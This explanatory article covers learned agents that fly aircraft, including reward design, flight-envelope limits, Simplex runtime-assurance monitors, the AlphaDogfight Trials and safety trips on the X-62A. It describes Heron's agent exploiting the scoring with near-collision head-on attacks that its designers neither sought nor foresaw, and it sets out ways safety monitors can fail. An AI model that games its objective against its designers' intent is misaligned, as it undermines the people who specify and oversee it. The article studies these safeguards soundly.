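# AI agents that fly aircraft to meet objectives, and the operating limits and safety cut-offs around them

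## How a learned agent differs from an autopilot, and what can limit it

Autopilots have flown aircraft for about a century, using control laws that engineers wrote. A pilot sets a heading, altitude or speed, and the autopilot holds it. A learned agent is a program that engineers train instead. They give it an objective, meaning a score to maximise or minimise, and run it through simulated flights until it has learned a rule for choosing control inputs. In the 2020s engineers began to fly full-size aircraft with learned agents, including the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter with a pilot aboard, and the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet.

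Engineers did not write the agent's rule, so they cannot check it by reading it. Test teams therefore limit what the agent may command and add safety cut-offs, which remove it from control.

### Where each one sits in the control chain

Several layers of control connect a mission goal to the movement of an aircraft's control surfaces. At the top, a person or a planning program picks the task, such as patrolling an area. The next layer turns the task into a path of waypoints, headings and altitudes. The layer below turns the path into a stream of manoeuvre commands, usually load factor, roll rate and throttle for a fast jet. Load factor, written $N_z$ and expressed in g, is lift divided by weight, so at 3 g the lift is three times the aircraft's weight. The lowest layer converts these commands into deflections of the elevator, ailerons and rudder, and keeps the aircraft stable.

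*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lockheed Martin software module on the X-62A that converts a load-factor command into a pitch rate. Lower layers then calculate the surface deflections that will produce that pitch rate. Roll-rate commands go straight to the lower layers.

An autopilot is in the middle of this chain. *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a turn to a heading of 270 degrees. After the pilot dials in the heading, the autopilot reads the present heading and bank, calculates which way and how far to turn, and picks a bank angle, usually 30 degrees or less. Electric servos then move the control surfaces. An F-16 simulator in *Learning to Reach, Swim, Walk and Fly in One Trial* (2021) divides the work in the same way, with an autopilot setting reference values and a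 low-level controller tracking them.

Learned agents have issued commands at different levels of aircraft control. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, a presentation by Bowers and Thomas from a US Air Force test squadron and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes agents on the XQ-58A that commanded load factor, roll rate and throttle. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent, built for a contest of simulated dogfights, that worked one level lower, with aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle inputs 50 times a second. This agent replaced the pilot's inputs, but the F-16's own flight control system still stabilised the aircraft. That makes the agent easier to limit, because all its commands pass through code that engineers wrote.

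### Control by formula and control by objective

The plainest altitude hold, in a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, makes the elevator command proportional to the altitude error and wraps this around an inner loop that damps the aircraft's pitching. Singletary and colleagues give a fuller law, which also works in a turn and outputs a load factor:

$$u_z = \frac{1}{\cos\phi}\,\bigl(1 + K_H(H^* - H) - K_\theta\,\theta\bigr)$$

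Here $H^*$ is the target altitude, $H$ the present altitude, $\phi$ the bank angle and $\theta$ the pitch angle. The two $K$s are gains, fixed numbers that an engineer tunes. With the wings level and the aircraft on target, both corrections are zero and the command is 1 g. If $K_H$ is 0.001 per foot (an invented figure) and the aircraft has sunk 100 feet, the command rises to 1.1 g and the aircraft starts to climb. As the nose comes up, the $\theta$ term reduces the command so that the aircraft does not overshoot its target. The factor in front makes up for the vertical lift lost in a bank. An engineer can explain the reason for each term, and each set of instrument readings has exactly one correct output.

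A learned agent needs four other terms. The *state* is the situation at one moment, as numbers: position, velocity, attitude, fuel and, in a dogfight, the same sort of data about the opponent. The *action* is the set of control inputs the agent issues in response. The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that leads from states to actions. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each step, and the formula that computes it is the reward function, another name for the objective. Reinforcement learning is a search, by trial and error, for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

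$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Bigr]$$

Pope and colleagues add a bonus for varied actions, which keeps the agent exploring during training, and a discount that gives later rewards less weight.

This expression has no term for altitude, so a designer who wants altitude hold has to put it into the reward, for example as minus the distance from the target height. Training then produces a policy that scores well on that reward. The policy may behave much like the feedback law above, but it may also pull 7 g to correct an error of ten feet, because the reward has no penalty for load factor. The policy is usually a neural network. The networks in Pope and colleagues' agent had a hidden layer of 12,288 artificial neurons, and no engineer could explain the purpose of a single weight in it as one can explain $K_H$.

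A learned agent can be deterministic, though people often conclude that it must be random. Pope and colleagues wrote that the autopilots then in service were limited to "deterministic and rule-based approaches", and the two adjectives appear together so often that they are easily mistaken for one property. During training, the policy assigns probabilities to actions and samples from them. Afterwards, engineers can freeze the weights and have the network output its most probable action every time, so that the same input always produces the same command, as with the feedback law. A test team can then replay a recorded flight on the ground and get identical outputs. The team still can't foresee the output for an input that has not yet come up, and no two flights present quite the same inputs.

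The main difference between an autopilot and a learned agent is what counts as correct behaviour. For an altitude hold, the correct output is the one the formula gives, and any other output is a fault. For a learned agent, correct behaviour is whatever scores well on the objective, and several manoeuvres may do that, including ones nobody on the team had thought of. Search (2026), in *A Rulebook for Surprises*, describes machine behaviour that is "both correct and unexpected" as something new that operators have to handle. Search is a test pilot and was the first in the US Air Force to operate the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed combat aircraft built to accompany crewed fighters. In one of the essay's examples, a patrol area loses a corner, and a human pilot would shift the route slightly, whereas an agent might cut the corner to cover more ground.

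An operator surprised by an agent's behavior can't tell from that alone whether the behavior is clever or wrong. On the first live flight of the autonomy software for these aircraft, the agent had to hold an altitude and an airspeed inside an area on the map, so it had to work out which way to turn. Search notes that this would have been easy for an autopilot with pre-coded rules. The aircraft made an inappropriate turn, and Search stepped in with a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision.

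Ordinary autopilots also surprise pilots, sometimes fatally. The FAA warns pilots not to push on the controls to help an engaged autopilot, because some autopilots have responded by trimming to the limit, and in more than a few cases the aircraft crashed. It also notes that an autopilot told to climb faster than the engine can sustain will fly the aircraft into a stall. But in each case, an investigator can find the rule that produced the behaviour, and an engineer can change it.

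### The flight envelope

The flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes, load factors and attitudes at which an aircraft can fly without stalling or breaking. One calculation shows how its edges depend on each other. In a level turn the wings tilt, and only the vertical part of their lift holds the aircraft up. That part must equal the weight, so lift times $\cos\phi$ equals weight and

$$N_z = \frac{1}{\cos\phi}.$$

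At 60 degrees of bank the cosine is one half, so the turn takes 2 g. The most lift a wing can produce before it stalls grows with the square of airspeed. To produce twice the lift, the aircraft must therefore fly at least $\sqrt{2}$ times its normal stall speed, or about 41 percent faster. An aeroplane that stalls at 50 knots in straight flight will stall at about 71 knots in this turn. The FAA's handbook on aerodynamics gives 5.76 g for a level turn at 80 degrees, and a stall speed of 100 knots for the same 50-knot aeroplane if the pilot pulls 4 g.

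The strength of the airframe sets the other limit. US rules give a light aeroplane in the "normal" category a limit load factor of 3.8 g. It must withstand that load without damage and one and a half times as much without failing, though parts may bend in between. Speed determines whether the aircraft stalls or reaches its load limit first. In an example from Big Bend Community College, 134 knots is the lowest speed at which an aircraft with a 4.4 g limit can reach that load. Below that speed the wing stalls first, and above it a hard enough pull on the controls can damage the airframe.

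An agent may normally use only part of the flight envelope. This smaller operating envelope has extra boundaries for airspace, minimum altitude and the purpose of the test.

### Eight kinds of limit and cut-off

The mechanisms that keep an agent inside its operating envelope differ mostly in how much of the aircraft must still work after they act.

| Constraint | What it monitors | What it does | What must still work afterwards |
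|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | The simulated aircraft, during training only | Lowers the score when the agent nears or breaks a limit | The agent itself, including in conditions the simulator left out |
| Command limiter | The size of each command | Clips the command to a fixed minimum and maximum | The agent, which goes on flying, and the flight controls |
| Envelope protection | Angle of attack, load factor, airspeed | Reduces or overrides commands that would stall or overload the aircraft | The sensors, the flight controls and the agent |
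| Geofence | Position and velocity relative to a boundary | Turns the aircraft away or triggers a cut-off | Navigation, and enough room to turn |
| Safety trip | Altitude, speed, load factor or attitude against set limits | Removes the agent from control | Another pilot or controller, able to take over in whatever attitude the aircraft is in |
| Manual disengagement | Whatever the safety pilot can see or hear | Removes the agent when the pilot decides to | The pilot's controls or radio link, and the pilot's flying skill |
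| Flight termination | The aircraft's track and the health of its radio link | Ends the flight by stopping the engine, opening a parachute or forcing a descent | A separate receiver and power supply, and empty ground below |
| Runtime assurance | The aircraft's state, and whether a recovery is still possible | Substitutes or corrects the agent's commands | The monitor, the sensors and a backup controller |

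A penalty in training is the weakest of these, since it shapes what the agent tends to do but can't block any action. It can also make the agent worse at its task. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained controllers for a simulated F-16 that had to settle between 50 and 150 feet while staying in a corridor 400 feet wide. Settings that favoured the corridor kept the aircraft inside it more often but brought it to the target height less often. Better technique recovers much of the loss. The paper's tuned controller settled 70 times as often as a standard method with a similar safety record, though it was still slightly less safe than a more cautious setting of the same method.

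A command limiter keeps each command within fixed bounds and takes one line of code. For a command that must stay between −1 and 1, it is $\max(-1, \min(1, u))$. It works well on load factor, because the aircraft's load factor follows the command after a short lag, so capping the command nearly caps the load factor. It can't cap altitude this way, because altitude depends on everything the agent has commanded over the past minute. It also doesn't account for airspeed. An aeroplane that stalls at 50 knots in level flight can produce at most $(80/50)^2$, or about 2.6 g, at 80 knots, so a limiter set at 3.8 g would allow a 3 g command that stalls the wing. Bowers and Thomas found two more gaps on the XQ-58A, where the limiters could not block dangerous combinations of permitted inputs or a growing oscillation made of inputs that were each within bounds. Human pilots have the same problem, and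 the FAA warns that even at speeds where one full control movement is safe, repeated full movements, or full movements in two axes at once, can break the aircraft.

Envelope protection closes the airspeed gap because it works from angle of attack and load factor in flight. It also limits the commands of other safety systems. In a simulation reported in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), an automatic dive recovery commanded the hardest pull-up available, and the envelope protection reduced the commanded pitch rate to keep the aircraft within its load-factor limit.

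Boundaries in space are difficult to enforce because an aircraft cannot stop at a line. The radius of a level turn is $V^2/(g\tan\phi)$. A jet at 200 metres per second in a 60-degree bank needs about 2.4 kilometres, so if it is heading straight at a geofence, it must begin the turn at least that far inside, plus whatever distance it covers while rolling into the bank. Altitude floors work the same way. An aircraft in a shallow descent, losing 50 metres of height per second, needs about 127 metres to level off if it can manage a net upward acceleration of 1 g. If it is still descending at that rate 100 metres above the floor, it has not yet broken the limit but can no longer avoid doing so. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *allowed* states, which satisfy every limit now, from *safe* states, from which the aircraft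 can go on satisfying them. A cut-off that checks only whether the current state is allowed will sometimes act too late.

After a safety trip, someone or something else has to fly. On the XQ-58A, an automatic transition brought roll and pitch to zero, steadied the aircraft at its current speed and gave control to a remote pilot. The trip's effectiveness therefore depended on the transition software, the radio link and the remote pilot. Manual disengagement adds the time a human needs to notice a problem and decide. For conventional autopilots, the FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* says that disengaging the automation gives the pilot direct control and may remove the cause of the trouble, so it recommends that pilots stay practised at flying by hand. It adds that untrained pilots often react to an upset with surprise or startle. Flight termination needs no handover because it sacrifices the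 aircraft, and its designers put it on separate hardware so that it will still work when everything else has failed.

### The Simplex arrangement

Runtime assurance is the only entry in the table meant to address the question of safe states directly. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates its standard layout, Simplex, to the late 1990s. The learned agent, which is treated as untrusted, normally flies the aircraft. A backup controller runs alongside it and has a simple job, such as rolling level and pulling up, or circling at constant altitude. A monitor checks whether the agent's next command is acceptable, and a switch connects one of the two controllers to the aircraft.

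In the version that Hobbs and colleagues set out for systems too complicated to analyse in advance, the monitor repeats a short routine many times a second:

1. It takes the agent's command and uses a model of the aircraft to predict the state one step later.
2. From that predicted state, it simulates the backup controller flying for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the simulated path stays within every limit and ends in a condition the aircraft can hold indefinitely, such as a circle in clear air, the agent's command goes through.
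4. If not, the backup controller flies.

Because the monitor always looks one step ahead, when a command fails the check, the aircraft is still in a state from which the previous check found a way out. This proof does not depend on how the agent works internally. The main advantage for learned agents is that a team can retrain or replace the agent without repeating the proof, and a bigger network does not make the proof harder.

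The guarantee holds only for the model of the aircraft, and real aircraft depart from their models, so designers add buffers. It also depends on the sensors. If the attitude reference fails, an automatic pull-up could in principle roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so designers add checks for missing or implausible data. Finally, the guarantee covers only the limits someone has specified. A turn in the wrong direction, like the one Search corrected, can leave speed, altitude and load factor within bounds. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to a team's confidence in the main controller and cannot replace it.

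Researchers disagree about how much must be proved about the backup in advance. In the 2017 paper, engineers certify both the backup and the switching logic beforehand. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the usual requirement, a recovery region from which the trusted controller can always bring the system back. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues drop the advance proof and check each recovery in flight. In their simulations, neural networks steered groups of F-16s without collision despite occasionally outputting unsafe commands. A second copy of the agent would make a poor backup under any of these schemes because duplicates remain vulnerable to faults in their shared design (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026).

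The setting of the switch is also a compromise, because acting earlier catches more dangerous manoeuvres but interrupts more that would have ended safely. Returning control to the agent as soon as the danger passes can make the aircraft switch rapidly between the two controllers, so some systems keep the backup in control until a separate release condition is met. Others avoid the abrupt change by blending the two sets of commands as the aircraft nears a limit, and control barrier functions were flown on the X-62A for this purpose.

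When an aircraft approaches several limits at once, the recoveries can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft about to hit the ground and cross a geofence. A modular system, with a separate monitor and recovery for each hazard, avoids the ground first and may cross the geofence while doing so. An integrated system can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs considerably more and takes longer to develop.

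## The AlphaDogfight Trials: what simulated agents did with their objectives

In August 2020 a learned agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. These fights ended the AlphaDogfight Trials, which the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran. Agents have since flown real fighters, but the trials still give the clearest public view of an air-combat objective, because Lockheed Martin's team, which came second, published both the contest's scoring rule and the rewards it used in training.

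Before moving on to real aircraft, DARPA wanted to know whether agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, the turns and pursuits of a one-on-one fight. It chose eight teams, including a university research institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation around an open-source model of the F-16. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) recounts how the teams' agents first fought opponents that the laboratory had made, in November 2019 and January 2020. The simplest opponent flew straight and level, and the best had learned by playing against itself. The teams' agents then fought one another in May, and the three-day final was broadcast on YouTube in August.

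Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the last round, and its agent then faced a human pilot. The pilot, known only by the call sign Banger, had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course and flew with a virtual-reality headset and replica controls. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a Navy squadron commander reviewed the five fights and counted 15 valid gun attacks by the agent and none by Banger.

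*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lockheed Martin's agent, like Heron's, won all five of its fights against an instructor pilot, and that four agents in total beat the human. Any explanation of these wins therefore has to consider the simulator and scoring that the agents shared.

### What a hit was worth

The simulator had no bullets. Each aircraft started with a health of 1 and lost health whenever its opponent's nose pointed to within one degree of it at a distance between 500 and 3,000 feet. The loss per second depended on the distance $d$ in feet:

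$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

Outside that range, $D$ was zero. At 2,000 feet the formula gives 0.4 per second, so a kill takes two and a half seconds of steady aim. At 500 feet it gives 1.0 per second, so a kill takes one second.

A head-on pass is worth a lot under this rule. Suppose that two jets close nose to nose at a steady $v$ feet per second and one of them holds its aim all the way in. The total damage it does is

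$$\frac{1}{v}\int_{500}^{3000}\frac{3000-x}{2500}\,dx = \frac{1250}{v}.$$

The squadron commander in The War Zone put the firing window in such a pass at around three seconds. Covering 2,500 feet in that time means closing at about 833 feet per second. At that speed, the total damage is 1.5, and 1.0 is enough for a kill. Half of the damage occurs as the range closes from about 1,230 feet to 500 feet.

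The simulator also gave each agent a reward for the whole fight, which could last up to 300 seconds. An agent that survived received its opponent's accumulated damage, averaged over the 300 seconds, so a kill after 10 seconds was worth about 0.97 and a kill after 150 seconds about 0.5. An agent that died received nothing. Nonfatal damage to an agent didn't reduce its reward, so a win with one percent of health left scored as well as a win with full health.

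### Heron's head-on attacks

Heron's agent turned towards its opponent at the start of each fight, flew straight at it while firing, and veered off at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, and that it had 213 kills and 16 deaths against the other teams' agents.

The U.S. Navy's *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01*, a guide for student pilots, requires a 500-foot bubble around each aircraft, sets 1,000 feet as the minimum range for tracking with guns and prohibits head-on gun attacks. The simulator had no such rules and gave its highest rate of reward at 500 feet, half the Navy's minimum range for tracking with guns.

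Agents earned no points for closing the last few hundred feet, but the scoring made doing so hard to avoid. At 833 feet per second, an aircraft that holds its aim down to 500 feet has 0.6 seconds left before it reaches its opponent. Even an instant 9 g pull would move it only about 50 feet sideways in that time. If both aircraft pull in opposite directions, they pass about 100 feet apart. An agent that earns every available point in a head-on pass therefore can't also stay outside a 500-foot bubble around its opponent.

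Heron's agent learned to take head-on shots without being programmed to do so. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, described a simple reward based mainly on the angle between the agent's nose and the target, and the distance to the target. Heron trained a league of agents against each other and kept the ones that won most. Darcey guessed that once the agents were all good at classic manoeuvring, they could rarely get behind one another, so many fights ended in draws. Agents that had found the head-on shot could win such fights, he suggested, and so rose through the league. When an opponent refused the head-on pass, Heron's agent could still turn with it, get behind it and shoot.

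The tactic also needed very accurate aim. At 500 feet, a one-degree error is less than nine feet. Heron limited its agent to about 10 control changes a second, while most rivals seemed to use 50. Benjamin Bell, the agent's lead developer, said in a live YouTube Q&A reported by Aviation Today that the limit smoothed the agent's control and forced it to line up a path that would keep the opponent in its sights for the next three seconds. Steady aim decided fights between two agents, because two aircraft pointing at each other are the same distance apart and so take damage at the same rate. In Aviation Week's article *DARPA*, Bell said that Heron won many of its fights with Lockheed Martin in the fractions of a second when Lockheed's aim slipped.

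### Inside Lockheed Martin's agent

Lockheed Martin's agent split the task between three policies and a selector. Each policy received several dozen numbers: its aircraft's altitude, attitude, speeds, accelerations, control positions and fuel, the opponent's position and motion, and the changes in many of these values over the previous 10 steps, or a fifth of a second. Each policy could fly a whole fight alone, setting the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times a second. The policies had the same network design but differed in the situations they trained on and, above all, in their rewards.

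The *control zone* policy learned to sit behind the opponent, in the region where an opponent can hardly shake off its pursuer. Retired fighter pilots helped to design its reward, which was a sum of six terms:

$$R_{\text{zone}} = R_{\text{position}} + R_{\text{closure}} + R_{\text{hit}} + R_{\text{hit by}} + R_{\text{deck}} + R_{\text{too close}}$$

The position term paid for being behind the opponent with the nose on it, and charged for the reverse. The closure term paid for gaining on an opponent during a chase and charged for letting a pursuer gain. The next two paid for scoring with the gun and charged for being in the other aircraft's sights. The last two charged for flying too low and for crowding an opponent from behind, where a pursuer risks overshooting and becoming the target. (The printed formula for the too-close term appears to conflict with that description in its sign.)

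The *aggressive shooter* and the *conservative shooter* shared a shorter sum:

$$R_{\text{shooter}} = R_{\text{track}} + R_{\text{hit}} + R_{\text{hit by}} + R_{\text{deck}}$$

Here the track term penalized any angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, wherever the two aircraft were. This sum also had no position term and no too-close penalty, so only the risk of being hit in return made a frontal attack worse than one from the rear, and the shooters learned to attack head-on.

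The two shooters differed in whether range affected the weight of a hit. For the conservative shooter, a hit had a weight of 3 and being hit a weight of −3 at any range, and it learned to hold a scoring position even when the damage was small. For the aggressive shooter, close hits counted for more, as in the contest's rule. It learned to take the most damaging shots, which often left it open to a counterattack.

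Ten times a second, the selector chose which of the three policies should fly. Lockheed's team froze the policies before training the selector. Against any single opponent, the selector did at least as well as the best of the three, and across several opponents it did much better than any of them.

Its reward stayed close to the contest's scoring, with some terms added to help it learn. One version trained on the gun terms alone, and its wins exceeded its losses by 91 across three test opponents. Two later versions, with terms for aim and altitude, reached 119 and 126, although the team had also changed the starting positions by then. Adding such terms is known as reward shaping. It gives the agent more frequent feedback, but DeMay and colleagues warn that it tends to encourage behaviour that the designers did not intend and can steer the agent away from the best solution.

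### The altitude floor

The contest set its "hard deck", an imaginary ground, at 1,000 feet. An aircraft that dipped below it lost the fight, but one at 1,300 feet received no penalty for being low. A descending aircraft can be unable to pull up in time while it is still well above the hard deck. With the 1 g recovery assumed earlier, an aircraft at 1,300 feet must be descending at no more than about 140 feet per second to stay above it. If the reward changes only at the hard deck, an agent gets no signal that it is descending too fast until it has already lost.

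Lockheed's deck term penalized the agent for flying below a minimum altitude, and the team biased a quarter of the training fights towards low starting altitudes. Most of the problem went away. In the team's published tests of 13 versions of the agent against three opponents, 30 of the 984 losses (about 3 percent) still came from flying below the minimum, even though all the policies that the selector could choose from were trained with a deck penalty.

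Heron's agents did worse at first. Bell told Aviation Week that in earlier trials they flew below the floor in almost half of their defensive situations, and that the company made fixing this its priority for the final. In the fifth fight, Banger tried to use the weakness by dragging the agent down to the floor, but it stayed above the floor and won. Another of the four finalists crashed three times on the same day, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

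### How Lockheed's agent lost the final

In most of the 20 fights in the final, Lockheed's agent did not survive the first exchange of head-on fire, and Heron's came out with very little health left. Lockheed's agent scored 7 percent more hits, but from farther away, so each did less damage. Inside about 800 feet, Lockheed's agent tended to break off and position itself for the next pass, while Heron's continued its head-on attack. By the formula above, an agent that stops firing at 800 feet gives up about 23 percent of what a full pass is worth. When Lockheed's agent did survive the first exchange, it usually got into a commanding position.

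Pope and colleagues suspected that this caution came from how they had trained the agent. They had multiplied the health of both aircraft by ten during training. A perfect pass that does 1.5 units of damage kills an opponent with a health of 1, but it takes only 15 percent from an opponent with a health of 10. No single pass could decide a training fight, so a good position for the next pass was worth more than the last few hundred feet of the current one. The agent also had no input for the opponent's health and earned nothing extra for finishing it off, so it could not tell when one more second of fire would win. The team did not retrain the agent to test these suspected causes. One of the gun rewards in their paper also shrinks below about 1,000 feet, which would encourage the same caution.

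### Differences of one part in a million

A policy with frozen weights gives the same command for the same input, but Lockheed's team found it hard to reproduce inputs exactly. Different processors round calculations slightly differently, and discrepancies of about one in a million were enough to change the outcome of fights.

Such a small difference can matter because of feedback. Each command changes the aircraft's next state, which becomes the next input, and a full five-minute fight has 15,000 of these steps. A tiny difference can also make the selector choose a different policy, after which the two fights have little in common.

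The team responded by truncating the numbers, so that values differing only in their last digits became identical. It did this first for the selector's inputs and outputs, then for the three policies as well. The selector-only version did slightly worse in tests than its predecessor, with 98 net wins compared with 111. Two versions with truncation throughout scored 116 and 134, but the only difference between those two was a day of training, so the gain is hard to attribute to truncation. Truncation also can't remove the problem entirely, because it can move two nearly equal numbers farther apart. For example, when cut to four decimals, 0.12339999 becomes 0.1233 and 0.12340001 becomes 0.1234.

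This means a result from the development computer may not hold on the aircraft's computer. A replay on the ground will match the flight exactly only if the ground computer's arithmetic matches the aircraft's exactly.

### What the simulation left out

The agents received the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft at every step, without sensor noise. A real pilot has to find the opponent first and can lose sight of it. Darcey agreed that this was a great advantage over the human and said the purpose was to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously.

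Banger, the human pilot, did not feel g-forces in the simulator. The last fight included a long turn at 9 g, which the squadron commander in The War Zone compared to holding that load for 30 seconds in a centrifuge and then going home for a nap. The absence of g-forces helped Banger, and the agents would have kept their advantage in a real cockpit.

In *Welcome to the future of air combat*, Hunt notes that the contest also left out missiles, radar, wingmen, other threats, fuel concerns, and rules of engagement. Hunt argues that the agent took account of only the next five to ten seconds, which would probably lose it a real battle involving several aircraft. This is a fair criticism of the tactic but a weak one of the contest, because the organisers chose a narrow problem on purpose.

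The agents also could not learn during the final, while the human could. A few months later, a gamer called Sungho earned five fights against Heron's agent by winning an online dogfighting tournament. Sungho lost the first several but kept adjusting, and became the first human to shoot the agent down, according to Overt Defense's *Gamer Pilot Scores Kill on Alpha Dogfight Trial Winner AI Falco* (2021). Heron credited the kill to human adaptability. One kill in five fights is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a fixed policy, which lets a patient opponent study the same behaviour in every fight.

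### Did the agents misbehave?

The Center for Public Integrity saw Heron's attacks as a sign that such systems need monitoring for "unintended consequences". The concern has some merit, since Heron's engineers had neither requested nor foreseen the tactic, and no instructor would have let a student try it. A pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose their own engine.

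The agents' behavior matched the scoring, which gave the highest reward at 500 feet, rewarded early kills more and didn't penalize damage short of death. The simulator also left out the training rules, and DARPA's program manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, told Aviation Week that both aircraft, including Banger's, were "routinely" breaking them. The U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering* manual describes the 500-foot bubble as a safety rule for training and says that in a real fight pilots must consider what the adversary can do. Banger said they would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot against a real enemy.

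The second reading, which puts the fault in the objective, fits the evidence better. It isn't very comforting, because an agent that follows its objective exactly will depart from what its designers wanted wherever the objective does. In this case, that meant a near-collision on almost every pass.

Lockheed's agent is a better example of an unintended consequence. If the team's suspicion is right, a convenience in training made the agent break off attacks it was about to win, which is a failure even by the contest's scoring. This behavior drew much less attention than Heron's charges because it looked like good airmanship. Pope and colleagues even suggested that the agent could become a trustworthy wingman where self-preservation matters most, a few lines after tracing its restraint to the inflated health. Caution that arose by accident could disappear the next time someone retrains the agent.

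Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that engineers added the structural limits missing from the simulations before agents flew a real fighter. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the agents broke no training rules in those flights.

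## The X-62A: safety trips around an unproven agent

The fighter in those flights was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Also called VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft), it has flown as an airborne simulator since the 1990s. With the right software, it handles like a C-17 transport or a business jet. That software is often experimental, so the aircraft needed a dependable way to return to handling like an F-16. The school let learned agents fly the jet by treating them as more experimental control software.

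It had done much the same in 2016, when students tested a controller that works out an unfamiliar aircraft's handling as it flies. In Ball's *VISTA gives TPS clearer view of new flight control system*, Chris Cotting, who advised the students and later became the school's director of research, said that the jet's safety trips let a team design a control law, try it in a simulator and fly it on the same day. The normal process would have taken months.

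### The layers between the agent and the aircraft

The agent runs on a Lockheed Martin system called SACS, the System for Autonomous Control of Simulation. SACS gives the agent the aircraft's state and passes the agent's commands to the VISTA Simulation System, or VSS, which contains a mathematical model of whatever aircraft the jet is imitating. The agents send commands as if to a simulated VISTA, and the real jet then follows the simulation, according to Que Harris, Lockheed's lead flight controls engineer for the X-62A. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes this explanation from a DARPA video.

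For the dogfighting agents, the X-62A, a modified F-16, simulated an F-16. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023) explains that individual F-16s perform slightly differently, and flying through a model removes the variation. This should also help an agent trained in simulation, because the real aircraft is designed to behave like a simulated one.

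The bottom layer is the F-16's original flight control system. Cotting told Breaking Defense that VSS and SACS are "completely independent" of it, and the Air Force used the first flights after the 2022 upgrade to check that the two systems had not disturbed it. The aircraft therefore still works as an ordinary F-16 when the upper layers are switched off.

According to *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), the agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot would. They had no special access to the lower layers.

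Two people oversee this software from the cockpit. The safety pilot sits in the back seat and can shut off the agent and the simulation at any time. This pilot is an F-16 instructor with special training on the X-62A, a qualification only three people held in late 2022. The person in front needs only to have passed a flight physical. On agent flights, the safety pilot flies to the right altitude and speed and engages the simulation. The person in front then loads an agent from a tablet, and a button in the cockpit gives it control.

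### What happens in a safety trip

An automatic monitor checks the aircraft against more than 200 limits during flight. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. According to The Air Current, engineers proved this system in the late 1990s, and the school left it unchanged when it installed the hardware for learned agents.

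Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot on the agent flights, called the experience "disconcerting". He said a pilot has to take a breath because "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better".

Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose that a trip fires when the jet is banked steeply and diving at 30 degrees at 200 metres per second (these figures are invented). Disconnecting the agent changes nothing about the flight path, so the jet goes on losing 100 metres of height each second. If it takes two seconds to roll upright, it loses 200 metres before the nose has begun to rise. Suppose the jet then pulls up with a net acceleration of 3 g. The radius of the pull-up is $V^2/3g$, about 1,360 metres, and the height lost on the way to level flight is

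$$\frac{V^2}{3g}\,(1-\cos 30^\circ) \approx 180 \text{ metres.}$$

This takes another three and a half seconds. By then, the jet has descended for more than five seconds and lost about 380 metres (1,250 feet) after the safety system responded correctly.

The limits therefore have to be set well short of the danger. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a proposed flight test, notes that the VSS confines experiments to a smaller envelope inside the F-16's full one. The gap between the two envelopes gives the safety pilot room to recover the aircraft. A trip also ends the manoeuvre outright, unlike the blended limits that Singletary and colleagues later tested on the same jet.

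The War Zone describes the safety trips as a part of the agents that defines the permitted flight envelope, avoids collisions and prevents unauthorised weapons use. That can't be true of the trips Gray and Cotting describe, which are decades older than the agents and work by disconnecting them. The agents did have their own safety rules, and the article probably confuses these with the trips.

### Why the tests counted as low risk

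Gray told The Air Current that the school was giving an aircraft to "completely unproven robots", but that every flight test was "low risk". In flight testing, "low risk" means that a test is no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

The rating makes sense given the limits on what a bad agent could do. If the agent commanded a violent manoeuvre, the F-16's own control system still lay between the command and the control surfaces. If the manoeuvre brought the jet near a limit, the safety trips disengaged the agent. If the agent stayed within the limits but flew steadily in the wrong direction, an instructor pilot on board could switch it off. None of these safeguards required anyone to trust the agent, so the rating is mainly an assessment of the X-62A and provides very little evidence about the agent itself. The same agent would need an entirely new assessment in an aircraft without the trips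 or the pilot.

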